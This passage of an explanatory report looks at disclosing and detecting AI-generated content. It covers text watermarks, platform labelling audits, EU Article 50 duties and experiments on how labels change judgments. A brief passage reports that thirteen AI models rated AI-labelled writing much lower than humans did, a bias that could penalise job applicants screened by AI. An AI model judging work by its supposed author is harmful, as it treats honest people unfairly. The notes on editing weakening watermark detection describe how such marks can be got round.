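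Suppose the list of favoured words covers half the vocabulary, and a 200-word text contains 130 of them. A person would use 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. The text has 30 more, so z is about 4.2. A human writer would get 130 or more by luck about once in 75,000 such texts.

The normal curve usually used for this test puts the chance of a person reaching this score by luck at one in 90,000, which is slightly too low. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found the same problem in experiments, where the z-test wrongly flagged more texts than predicted in theory. An error of this size hardly matters at z = 4.2, but short texts are much harder to judge. Thirteen favoured words out of 20 is also 65%, but z is only 1.3, and a person would reach that by luck about one time in eight.

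Claude's watermark, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, works somewhat differently. When several words would fit, a chatbot normally picks one using a random number. Claude instead uses a secret key and the few words that come before. Anthropic says each word is as likely as it would be without the watermark, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

### Involvement is not authorship

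A detected watermark shows that Claude was probably involved in a text, but not whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited it. If Claude only corrects the punctuation, the text may contain too few of its words for the watermark to be detected. But a translation carries the full watermark, because Claude chose every word. If a novelist writes a book in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the test can't distinguish the English version from a book that Claude came up with itself.

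Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same problem for press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate press releases that people drafted. A watermark would not have settled Mia Ballard's dispute with her accusers either, because Claude's mark carries no information about the user.

### Who marks what in 2026

Several AI developers now mark their output, partly because EU law requires it. Google and OpenAI both use SynthID to mark images (Simons, 2026, *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*). The main change for text came in the second half of 2026.

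| System | What it marks | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | Images, video and other files | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, and some camera and software makers |
| SynthID for images | Images | Google and OpenAI |
| Claude's text watermark | Text | Anthropic, worldwide |
| OpenAI's text watermark | Text | OpenAI, announced in October for ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, and optional for API customers |

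*OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) describes OpenAI's plans. The watermark catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive target, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). Editing makes detection much less reliable, as that title indicates. Two hundred tokens is about 150 words, so a typical email may be too short to check.

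Anyone can check a file for Claude's credentials with a free tool, but Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* limits the text detector to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, researchers and educational bodies, and to companies that must check their own output. A university can apply for access, but a student it accuses apparently can't, and would have to rely on the university to run the test and report the result honestly.

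Outsiders can't easily confirm that a watermark is present. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect one in Claude without the key. A published test found nothing in ten attempts on Claude Fable, a model that Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned test found a pattern in Fable but not in two other Claude models that were unmarked at the time. However, Fable refused many of the requests, and some kinds more than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An unmarked model from another developer could also show a shift just as large. One of the two other Claude models did show the pattern after Anthropic began marking it, which is decent evidence of a watermark but not proof.

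### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In May 2024, Meta began labelling images on its platforms "Made with AI". According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the company added the label when it detected industry-standard indicators of AI in an image or when users disclosed that they had used AI. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs.

Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found Instagram's "Made with AI" label on a picture of a basketball game that he had taken on film 40 years earlier. He suspected that using Adobe's cropping tool and flattening the image had triggered it, according to *Instagram's 'Made with AI' label swapped out for 'AI info'*. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reports that the photography site PetaPixel found that using Photoshop's generative fill on even a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger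 the label. Meta confirmed that retouching tools had added the indicators that trigger the label to images with only minor modifications.

The indicators may well have been accurate, since an AI tool had altered some of these files. The mistake was to treat a record of a small edit as a statement about the whole image. Readers make a similar mistake. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research by Altay and Gilardi, who linked people's scepticism about headlines labelled as AI-generated to an assumption that AI had done everything.

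In July 2024, Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which users could click for more detail. *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta's case study for Partnership on AI, presents the new label as covering content made or edited with AI. The label is no longer false for a retouched photograph, but it is much less useful, because a user who doesn't click sees the same two words on Souza's photograph of a basketball game and on a picture of a game that never took place. A label could instead state what the AI did, which a C2PA edit history can record.

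The error was at least corrected quickly, because the photographers could see the label, knew it was wrong and had an audience to complain to. When a detector flags a manuscript and an editor quietly rejects it, the writer has none of these advantages.

### How often platforms show the labels

Meta's problem in 2024 was labelling too much. Later tests found that platforms mostly label too little.

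In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora and confirmed that its Content Credentials included the phrase "Created using Generative AI". Reporters then uploaded it to eight social platforms, all of which removed the credentials. Only YouTube told users anything about the clip's origin. Its description, which users had to click to see, called the clip "altered or synthetic" without mentioning AI.

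The Post's test used a single video. The news outlet Indicator ran a larger audit the same month, publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% of images. This is compatible with its failure to label the Post's video, because it had promised to label only images.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

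| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved, and Google was adding C2PA records to its output more consistently. Whether a post got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, has explained why some labels were missing. Meta's AI tool records an image's origin in a field that Instagram reads but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube ignored. Pinterest recognised C2PA records from OpenAI but not from Google. So a platform can support a standard and still fail to label a post because another company stored the origin information in a different place.

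These tests probably overstate the share of AI content that platforms label, because all the test content came from tools made by large companies that had promised to mark their output. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a tool that marks nothing. The figures also don't cover real photographs mislabeled as AI, like Souza's. To measure those errors, an auditor would have to post real photographs, some lightly retouched, and count how many got an AI label.

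### The White House window

Where records are missing, people can disown real footage by calling it AI. On Monday 1 September 2025, a video spread online of someone tossing a black bag, and then something long and white, out of an upstairs window of the White House. In response to questions from TIME, a White House official said it was "a contractor who was doing regular maintenance while the President was gone". Hours later, on Tuesday, President Trump told reporters that the video was "probably AI-generated", according to Bennett (2025), in *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*

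Trump argued that the windows were sealed and too heavy to open. He also said, "If something happens that’s really bad, maybe I’ll have to just blame AI." An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) adds that the White House did not answer a question about the two conflicting accounts.

Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the video and found that the shadows were physically consistent and the flags moved naturally. He also found no AI watermark, but this is weaker evidence because many AI videos don't have one. Together with the official's statement, his analysis makes it very likely that the footage was real. This doesn't show that Trump was lying, because he had been at his golf club in Virginia that weekend and may not have known about the contractor.

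A signed record from the phone or camera could have helped only if a reporter had obtained the original file. The video spread through an Instagram account, and none of the platforms the Post tested a month later kept such records.

### Do false denials work?

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians gain support by calling a true story fake. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Of these, 11,820 read about a scandal and 3,467 watched it on video. The scandals were real insensitive or embarrassing statements by two Democrats and two Republicans, but the researchers wrote the politicians' responses.

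One false denial stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more. Another accused opponents of spreading misinformation. Two of the experiments, with 2,503 and 4,432 participants, compared text with video. The table shows how much each denial raised support, in standard deviations, compared with no response:

| Denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
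| "Nobody can tell what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | No reliable gain | No reliable gain |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | No reliable gain | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response would not support the politician. Either denial lowered this to 32–34%. The denials also swayed supporters of the other party.

It is less clear why the denials worked. Earlier experiments found no reliable drop in belief in the scandal. In the fifth, 2,838 participants answered a more direct question about whether the politician had really made the remark, and belief fell from 44% to about 35%. In the third, which had 2,996 participants, calling the story misinformation won more support than apologising, but not reliably more than a plain denial. Politicians may therefore gain little from the existence of deepfakes that they couldn't get from ordinary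 lying.

The results for video were reassuring, but they may no longer hold. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two video experiments, and both took place before Sora. The comparison between video and text is also imperfect, because politicians called the video a deepfake but only denied that the written story was true. People may find it harder to believe that someone built a fake than that someone misreported a remark.

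Many people who heard Trump's remark had already heard his staff confirm the story, but none of the participants in the experiments had heard the politician's staff do so. Hearing a confirmation first probably makes a denial less convincing, though the experiments can't show by how much.

### What people infer from a missing label

Once some AI content has a label, people may take everything else for human work. This is reasonable up to a point. If a is the share of posts that are AI-made and c is the share of those that the platform labels, then, assuming it never labels a real one:

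**AI share of unlabelled posts = a(1 − c) ÷ (a(1 − c) + 1 − a)**

Suppose 20% of posts are AI-made. At LinkedIn's labelling rate of 67%, about 8% of unlabelled posts are AI-made, so a missing label is useful evidence that a post is not. At Instagram's rate of 14%, the figure is 18%, so a missing label is almost no evidence. Users can't know how reliably a platform labels AI-made posts unless they have read the audits.

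The same applies to text. If ChatGPT wrote half of 1,000 long passages, and a watermark test caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, 100 of the 595 passages it didn't flag would be ChatGPT's. The test would miss more if people had edited the text or used chatbots that leave no watermark.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real photographs and six with AI images, and asked them to rate on a 100-point scale whether each event had really happened. Two-thirds of the participants saw labels on three of the AI images. A label lowered a picture's rating by about 9 points, and seeing labels raised the ratings of unlabelled pictures by about 2 points.

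That shift is small, and possibly smaller than it should have been. Half of the twelve pictures were AI images, but only three of the nine unlabelled ones were. A participant who knew this could sensibly have become much more confident in the unlabelled pictures. The rise was statistically significant only for the real photographs, although the study was too small to show that the AI images differed from them. On this evidence, labels don't make people badly overconfident in unlabelled content. But Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that even a small shift could matter across a whole platform.

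*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two larger experiments with 11,044 people, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. People believed an accurate post less, and were less willing to share it, when its image had an AI label.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU, found that labelling AI images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with them, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, describes this as overreliance on the labels in its summary of the study. Someone who posts an old photograph with a false caption could therefore benefit even from a labelling system that works perfectly, because the photograph is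 real and needs no label.

Labels also don't stop people from mistaking real photographs for AI images. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real agency photograph or a similar AI image, and many thought the real photograph was synthetic. Those who believed they had seen an AI image rated the news outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower, even when the photograph was real. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so some participants may have suspected the picture because they already distrusted the outlet. Labels on the AI images did little to correct mistaken beliefs about where the pictures came from.

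One possible remedy is to label human work too. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, in which adding "Verified" labels to true headlines removed the extra trust that people had placed in unlabelled ones. A signed record from a camera could do the same for photographs, so that a missing label would mean only that the origin is unknown. But that would put photographers with older equipment under suspicion. Souza's film camera, for example, could not have produced a signed record.

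## Laws that require AI to be disclosed, and what disclosure does

Until 2026, companies in the European Union could largely decide whether to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system or its output. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required this disclosure in several situations.

The duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system professionally, such as a newspaper that uses ChatGPT to summarise an article. The table follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

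| Duty | Who bears it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI | Provider | The AI is obvious |
| Mark generated images, video, audio and text so that software can detect them | Provider | Standard editing, or no substantial change to the input |
| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or categorising them by biometric data | Deployer | None beyond crime-fighting |
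| Label deepfakes | Deployer | Lighter rules for art, fiction and satire |
| Label text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Human review plus editorial responsibility |

Every duty also has an exception for systems that the law authorises to fight crime. An undercover AI agent does not have to be disclosed as AI, but a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public does. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

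### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

A chatbot's provider must design it so that people learn by the start of the exchange that no human is answering. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant". The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

The provider can leave out the notice if the AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission reads this exception narrowly and would allow it only where there is "almost no doubt left". A code-review chatbot that only professional developers can use qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website does not.

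The EU requires AI agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If the provider can't predict whether an agent will deal with people, it should instruct the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The rule doesn't apply in Philadelphia, but an agent that followed it on the city police's tip form would presumably have named Anthropic.

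The duty covers only direct contact between AI and people. If a customer-service employee has a chatbot draft a reply, reviews it properly and sends it, nobody has to tell the customer about the chatbot. Facebook's News Feed is also outside the duty, because ranking posts does not count as interacting with people, though the Digital Services Act covers the feed. Horizon would have been exempt because it was ordinary software, and a law about AI does not help people who take the blame for other kinds of program.

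### Marks for software and labels for people

Providers must both mark what their systems generate in a form that software can read and make the marks detectable. The marks can be signed records, watermarks or a combination, and must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' tools as far as is technically feasible.

People who don't run a check see no disclosure. The European Commission expects detection to be available to anyone who might come across the content, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision to limit its text detector to eligible organisations.

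Article 50 does not require AI-generated computer code to be marked, because code is meant for computers to run. It therefore does not help an engineer find out whether an agent or a colleague wrote a faulty line.

Deployers have to give people a label they can see or hear. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Under the guidelines, "existing" covers anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented politician counts, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Removing a passer-by or correcting the colours usually doesn't turn a photograph into a deepfake. Under that standard, many of the photographers whose pictures Instagram labelled "Made with AI" would have avoided the label.

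Someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity is exempt from the labelling duty and can post it on social media without a label. Article 50 doesn't require a platform that only hosts the post to add one, although the European Commission encourages platforms to preserve existing marks. A fake that spreads from a private account may therefore have only the provider's hidden mark, which platforms often ignored or removed in the tests by Indicator and The Washington Post.

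The rule for text is even narrower, covering only published text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The guidelines list AI-generated fantasy novels as an example of text outside the rule, so *Shy Girl* would presumably need no visible label even if a chatbot had written all of it.

### The exception for reviewed text

A newspaper that publishes an AI-generated summary of a council decision must label it unless a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and either a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it.

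The European Commission says the reviewer must have relevant knowledge, examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Correcting the grammar doesn't count as review, and neither does having a second AI check the first one's work. If an AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

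The exception lets an article that meets these conditions appear with no visible sign that a machine wrote it. A reader who finds a mistake still knows who is accountable for it.

There is a good case for that trade. People who read about a council decision mainly need an accurate summary, and a fact-check helps them more than a label does. The exception also gives publishers a reason to pay for checking. In the survey about the bot Valtteri, respondents cared who was responsible for the text's accuracy even when they refused to name an author.

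When a newspaper doesn't disclose its use of AI, the model's developer is less likely to learn about the model's errors. Suppose a model invents a quotation from a councillor and the editor misses it. The councillor complains, the newspaper prints a correction, and readers conclude that a reporter was careless. The developer hears about the error only if the editor knows which passages came from the model and reports it, and the editor may want to hide the failed fact-check.

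An editor who has to approve sixty articles a day is also in a moral crumple zone. Such cursory approval would not count as review under the guidelines. The guidelines also place the legal duty on the organisation, because employees who use AI under their company's instructions are not deployers. But readers will still blame the person whose name is on the article.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether anyone reviewed a text. A watermark, if it survived, would show only that AI was involved, which the exception allows. A regulator would have to ask the publisher for evidence of the review.

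### Dates, fines and the code of practice

The EU amended the AI Act just before Article 50 took effect. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, but did not change the substance of the disclosure duties.

It did give providers of systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). That period has now ended. Deployers don't have to label deepfakes made before 2 August, but they do have to label older AI text if they publish it after that date and no exception applies.

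Violating Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A small publisher with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €300,000, and a technology company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to the authorities.

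The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*, published in June 2026, gives companies a standard way to show that they comply. According to its web page, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, consider the code adequate. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers that have signed. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way.

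Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the code encourages providers to combine several kinds of mark because no single technique meets all of the Act's requirements. According to the law firm Philip Lee, the code also includes a commitment to act on reports of mislabelled content without undue delay. This provides a way to correct wrong labels, whereas the photographers on Instagram had to complain in public until Meta changed its wording.

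### China and California

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require more of platforms and private users. Providers must add visible labels to many kinds of AI content and hidden labels to the file's metadata, and users must declare AI content when they post it. Platforms then check the metadata and label a post as AI-generated if they find a hidden label, possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and suspected AI if they detect other signs.

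The third label can catch people who removed the mark, which closes a gap that the EU leaves open. It also puts human authors at risk, since a detector's mistake can become a public label on their work.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it doesn't apply to AI-written novels or news articles. It requires providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in their output, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50 of the EU AI Act.

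The amendment also added duties for large platforms starting in 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices starting in 2028. Device makers will have to offer a way to record where a picture came from, so California is also preparing to label human work.

### How a label changes readers' judgments

In *Exercises in Style* (1947), the French writer Raymond Queneau told one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. For *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (2025), Haverals and Martin took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. They then asked 556 people and 13 AI models which of two passages better matched the intended style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and others saw the labels swapped.

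| Label on GPT-4's version | People who preferred it | AI models that preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| AI (correct) | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Human (false) | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| **Bias (false label minus correct label)** | **13.7 points** | **34.3 points** |

The bias measures the swing between two opposite labels. A writer deciding whether to disclose faces a smaller loss, because the alternative to disclosing is usually no label. GPT-4 lost 7.5 points among people and 19.6 among AI models when correct labels were added.

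All 13 models were more biased than the average person. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. But AI systems already grade essays and screen job applications, and an applicant who admits to using AI may risk more with an AI screener than with a human one.

The human-author label named Queneau, so some participants may have deferred to a famous author. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with an "award-winning AI" against an unnamed human. The bias was about the same each time, but these repeats tested only AI models.

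A separate series of 16 online experiments suggests that fame is not the whole explanation for people either. Americans rated poems and stories written by ChatGPT, and some were told that the author was human. In one experiment with 2,753 participants, the supposed human author was described only as "a participant in a prior study". Participants who knew that ChatGPT was the author still rated the same stories lower for quality, creativity and enjoyment. Much of the difference seemed to come from how much effort participants thought had gone into the writing.

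The penalty varies, though. In an earlier experiment in the series, with 2,755 participants and the same two descriptions of the author, only enjoyment clearly dropped. In another, the label lowered ratings of creativity and enjoyment less when the characters were aliens.

### What a labelled message reveals about its sender

Thinking less of a personal message because of who or what wrote it can be a sensible inference, even though marking down an identical story for that reason can look like prejudice. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked 119 people to imagine that a friend called John had sent them a message either apologising to them or blaming them after a neighbourhood event went badly. Half of the messages were labelled as partly written with AI's help.

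Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write like this. The researchers combined the two ratings:

**Evidence of warmth = warm rating ÷ (warm rating + cold rating)**

A score of 0.5 means readers learn nothing about the sender from the message. Suppose an apology is rated 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one, giving a score of 0.8. If the label changes the ratings to 7 and 4, the score falls to 0.64. The apology still suggests a warm sender, but less strongly. These numbers are invented, but the real scores moved in the same direction. The label also made the blaming message weaker evidence that John was cold.

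In a second study, Khadpe and colleagues found that the label lowered ratings of the sender's warmth for thanks and apologies but not for boasts and blame. If people simply disliked AI users, the ratings should have fallen for all four.

A label disclosing AI use can correct a misattribution. If a chatbot wrote the expressions of regret in an apology, the recipient would be wrong to credit the sender with all of that regret. But the label can also protect someone who deserves blame. A person who sends a cruel message and mentions that AI helped may seem less cold than they are, even if the cruelty was their own idea.

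### When concealment pays

Writers who disclose their use of AI risk lower ratings as well as the loss of credit that the experiment with the blogger Robin found. That gives them a reason to say nothing:

**Concealment pays if: chance of exposure × loss if exposed < cost of disclosing**

Suppose a freelance writer would lose €2,000 worth of work by disclosing AI use, and €40,000 if a client found out about it later. The writer would lose less on average by hiding it as long as the chance of being found out is below 5%. Many writers who use AI to tidy their sentences could reasonably think their chance is that low.

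Harsher punishment would lower that threshold, but it would also do more harm to innocent writers whom a detector flags by mistake. Reliable watermarks are a better deterrent, since they mainly expose people who did use AI. Clients could also help by making disclosure less risky for writers. They could judge the work on its merits, or state in advance which uses of AI they accept.

Writers deciding whether to disclose their use of AI don't consider that nondisclosure makes the model's errors harder to correct. If a model invents a source in 500 articles and only 10% of the writers disclose that they used AI, the developer may conclude that invented sources are rare.

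Writers and editors can also prevent this without public disclosure. A writer can tell the editor which tool produced which passage, and the editor can report errors to the developer. Such a report would help the developer more than an icon that doesn't name the model. The exception for reviewed text would do much less harm to the correction loop if publishers recorded this information.

But private disclosure only works if the editor doesn't punish it, and after two book deals collapsed in 2026, a novelist might doubt that. It also does nothing for readers who care about authorship for its own sake. Someone who receives a letter of condolence wants to know whether the sender wrote it, and no editor can check that. The argument for telling readers is strongest in such cases and wherever people would act differently if they knew AI was used. It is weakest where AI only corrected the spelling,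 and the EU's rules sensibly don't require disclosure there.

### "AI", or what the AI did

*Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Bien-Aimé and colleagues that gave 269 American adults the same Associated Press health story, each under one of five bylines: "staff writer", "staff writer with AI tool", "staff writer with AI assistance", "staff writer with AI collaboration" or "by AI".

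Some of the readers thought AI had written most of the story and an editor had cleaned it up, while others thought a journalist had written it and used AI to check facts or improve the wording. Many who saw "by AI" still assumed that a person had been involved. Some who saw "staff writer" without a name suspected the newsroom of hiding an AI. Readers who knew more about how the media work were more likely to think AI had done most of the writing. Readers' general attitude to AI made no significant difference.

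Dolan calls many of these interpretations inaccurate, which is a little unfair to the readers. The text was the same under all five bylines, so readers couldn't tell what "AI assistance" meant. A newsroom could use the phrase for a spelling check or for a whole first draft.

The EU's icons are somewhat more informative. Deployers can choose from three, and PayTechLaw's *EU AI Act new AI transparency icons explained* sets out when to use each. "Fully AI-generated" is for content with no human elements or editorial control apart from the prompt, and "partially AI-modified" is for human-made content that AI has changed. The basic icon shows only that AI was involved, but deployers can add words to it. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that people in the Commission's tests recognised the basic icon better when it had a text label such as "modified". People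 who recognise the label may still not know what the AI did, since "modified" could refer to a voice, a face or the background.

Philip Lee gives a better example, a deepfake video labeled "voices generated with" followed by the basic icon. A viewer can then tell which part of the video to distrust.

The same approach would work for text. Instead of "written with AI assistance", a label could say "AI translated this article from German, and an editor checked the translation". A reader who notices a wrong figure could then check the German original, which the vaguer label doesn't mention. If the figure is wrong there too, the mistake came from the original. If it is right there, the error arose in translation and the editor missed it.

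Specific labels may be inaccurate, because a writer who consulted a chatbot ten times may not remember what it contributed, and outsiders cannot easily check the description. They also might not reduce the penalty for honest disclosure. Haverals and Martin tested alternative labels that changed the AI's prestige or used more neutral wording, but none that described a smaller role for the AI.

Deciding how much a label should say is also difficult. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, objected during the drafting of the code that the proposed label worked mainly as a warning and did not explain how AI was used. But it also cited research suggesting that people who get too much information may ignore warnings. The EU's basic icon can open a second layer with more detail, like Meta's "AI info" label, but readers who don't click won't see it. The part that everyone sees should therefore name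 the task, as in "AI translation" or "AI voices", and the second layer can name the tool and the person who checked its work.
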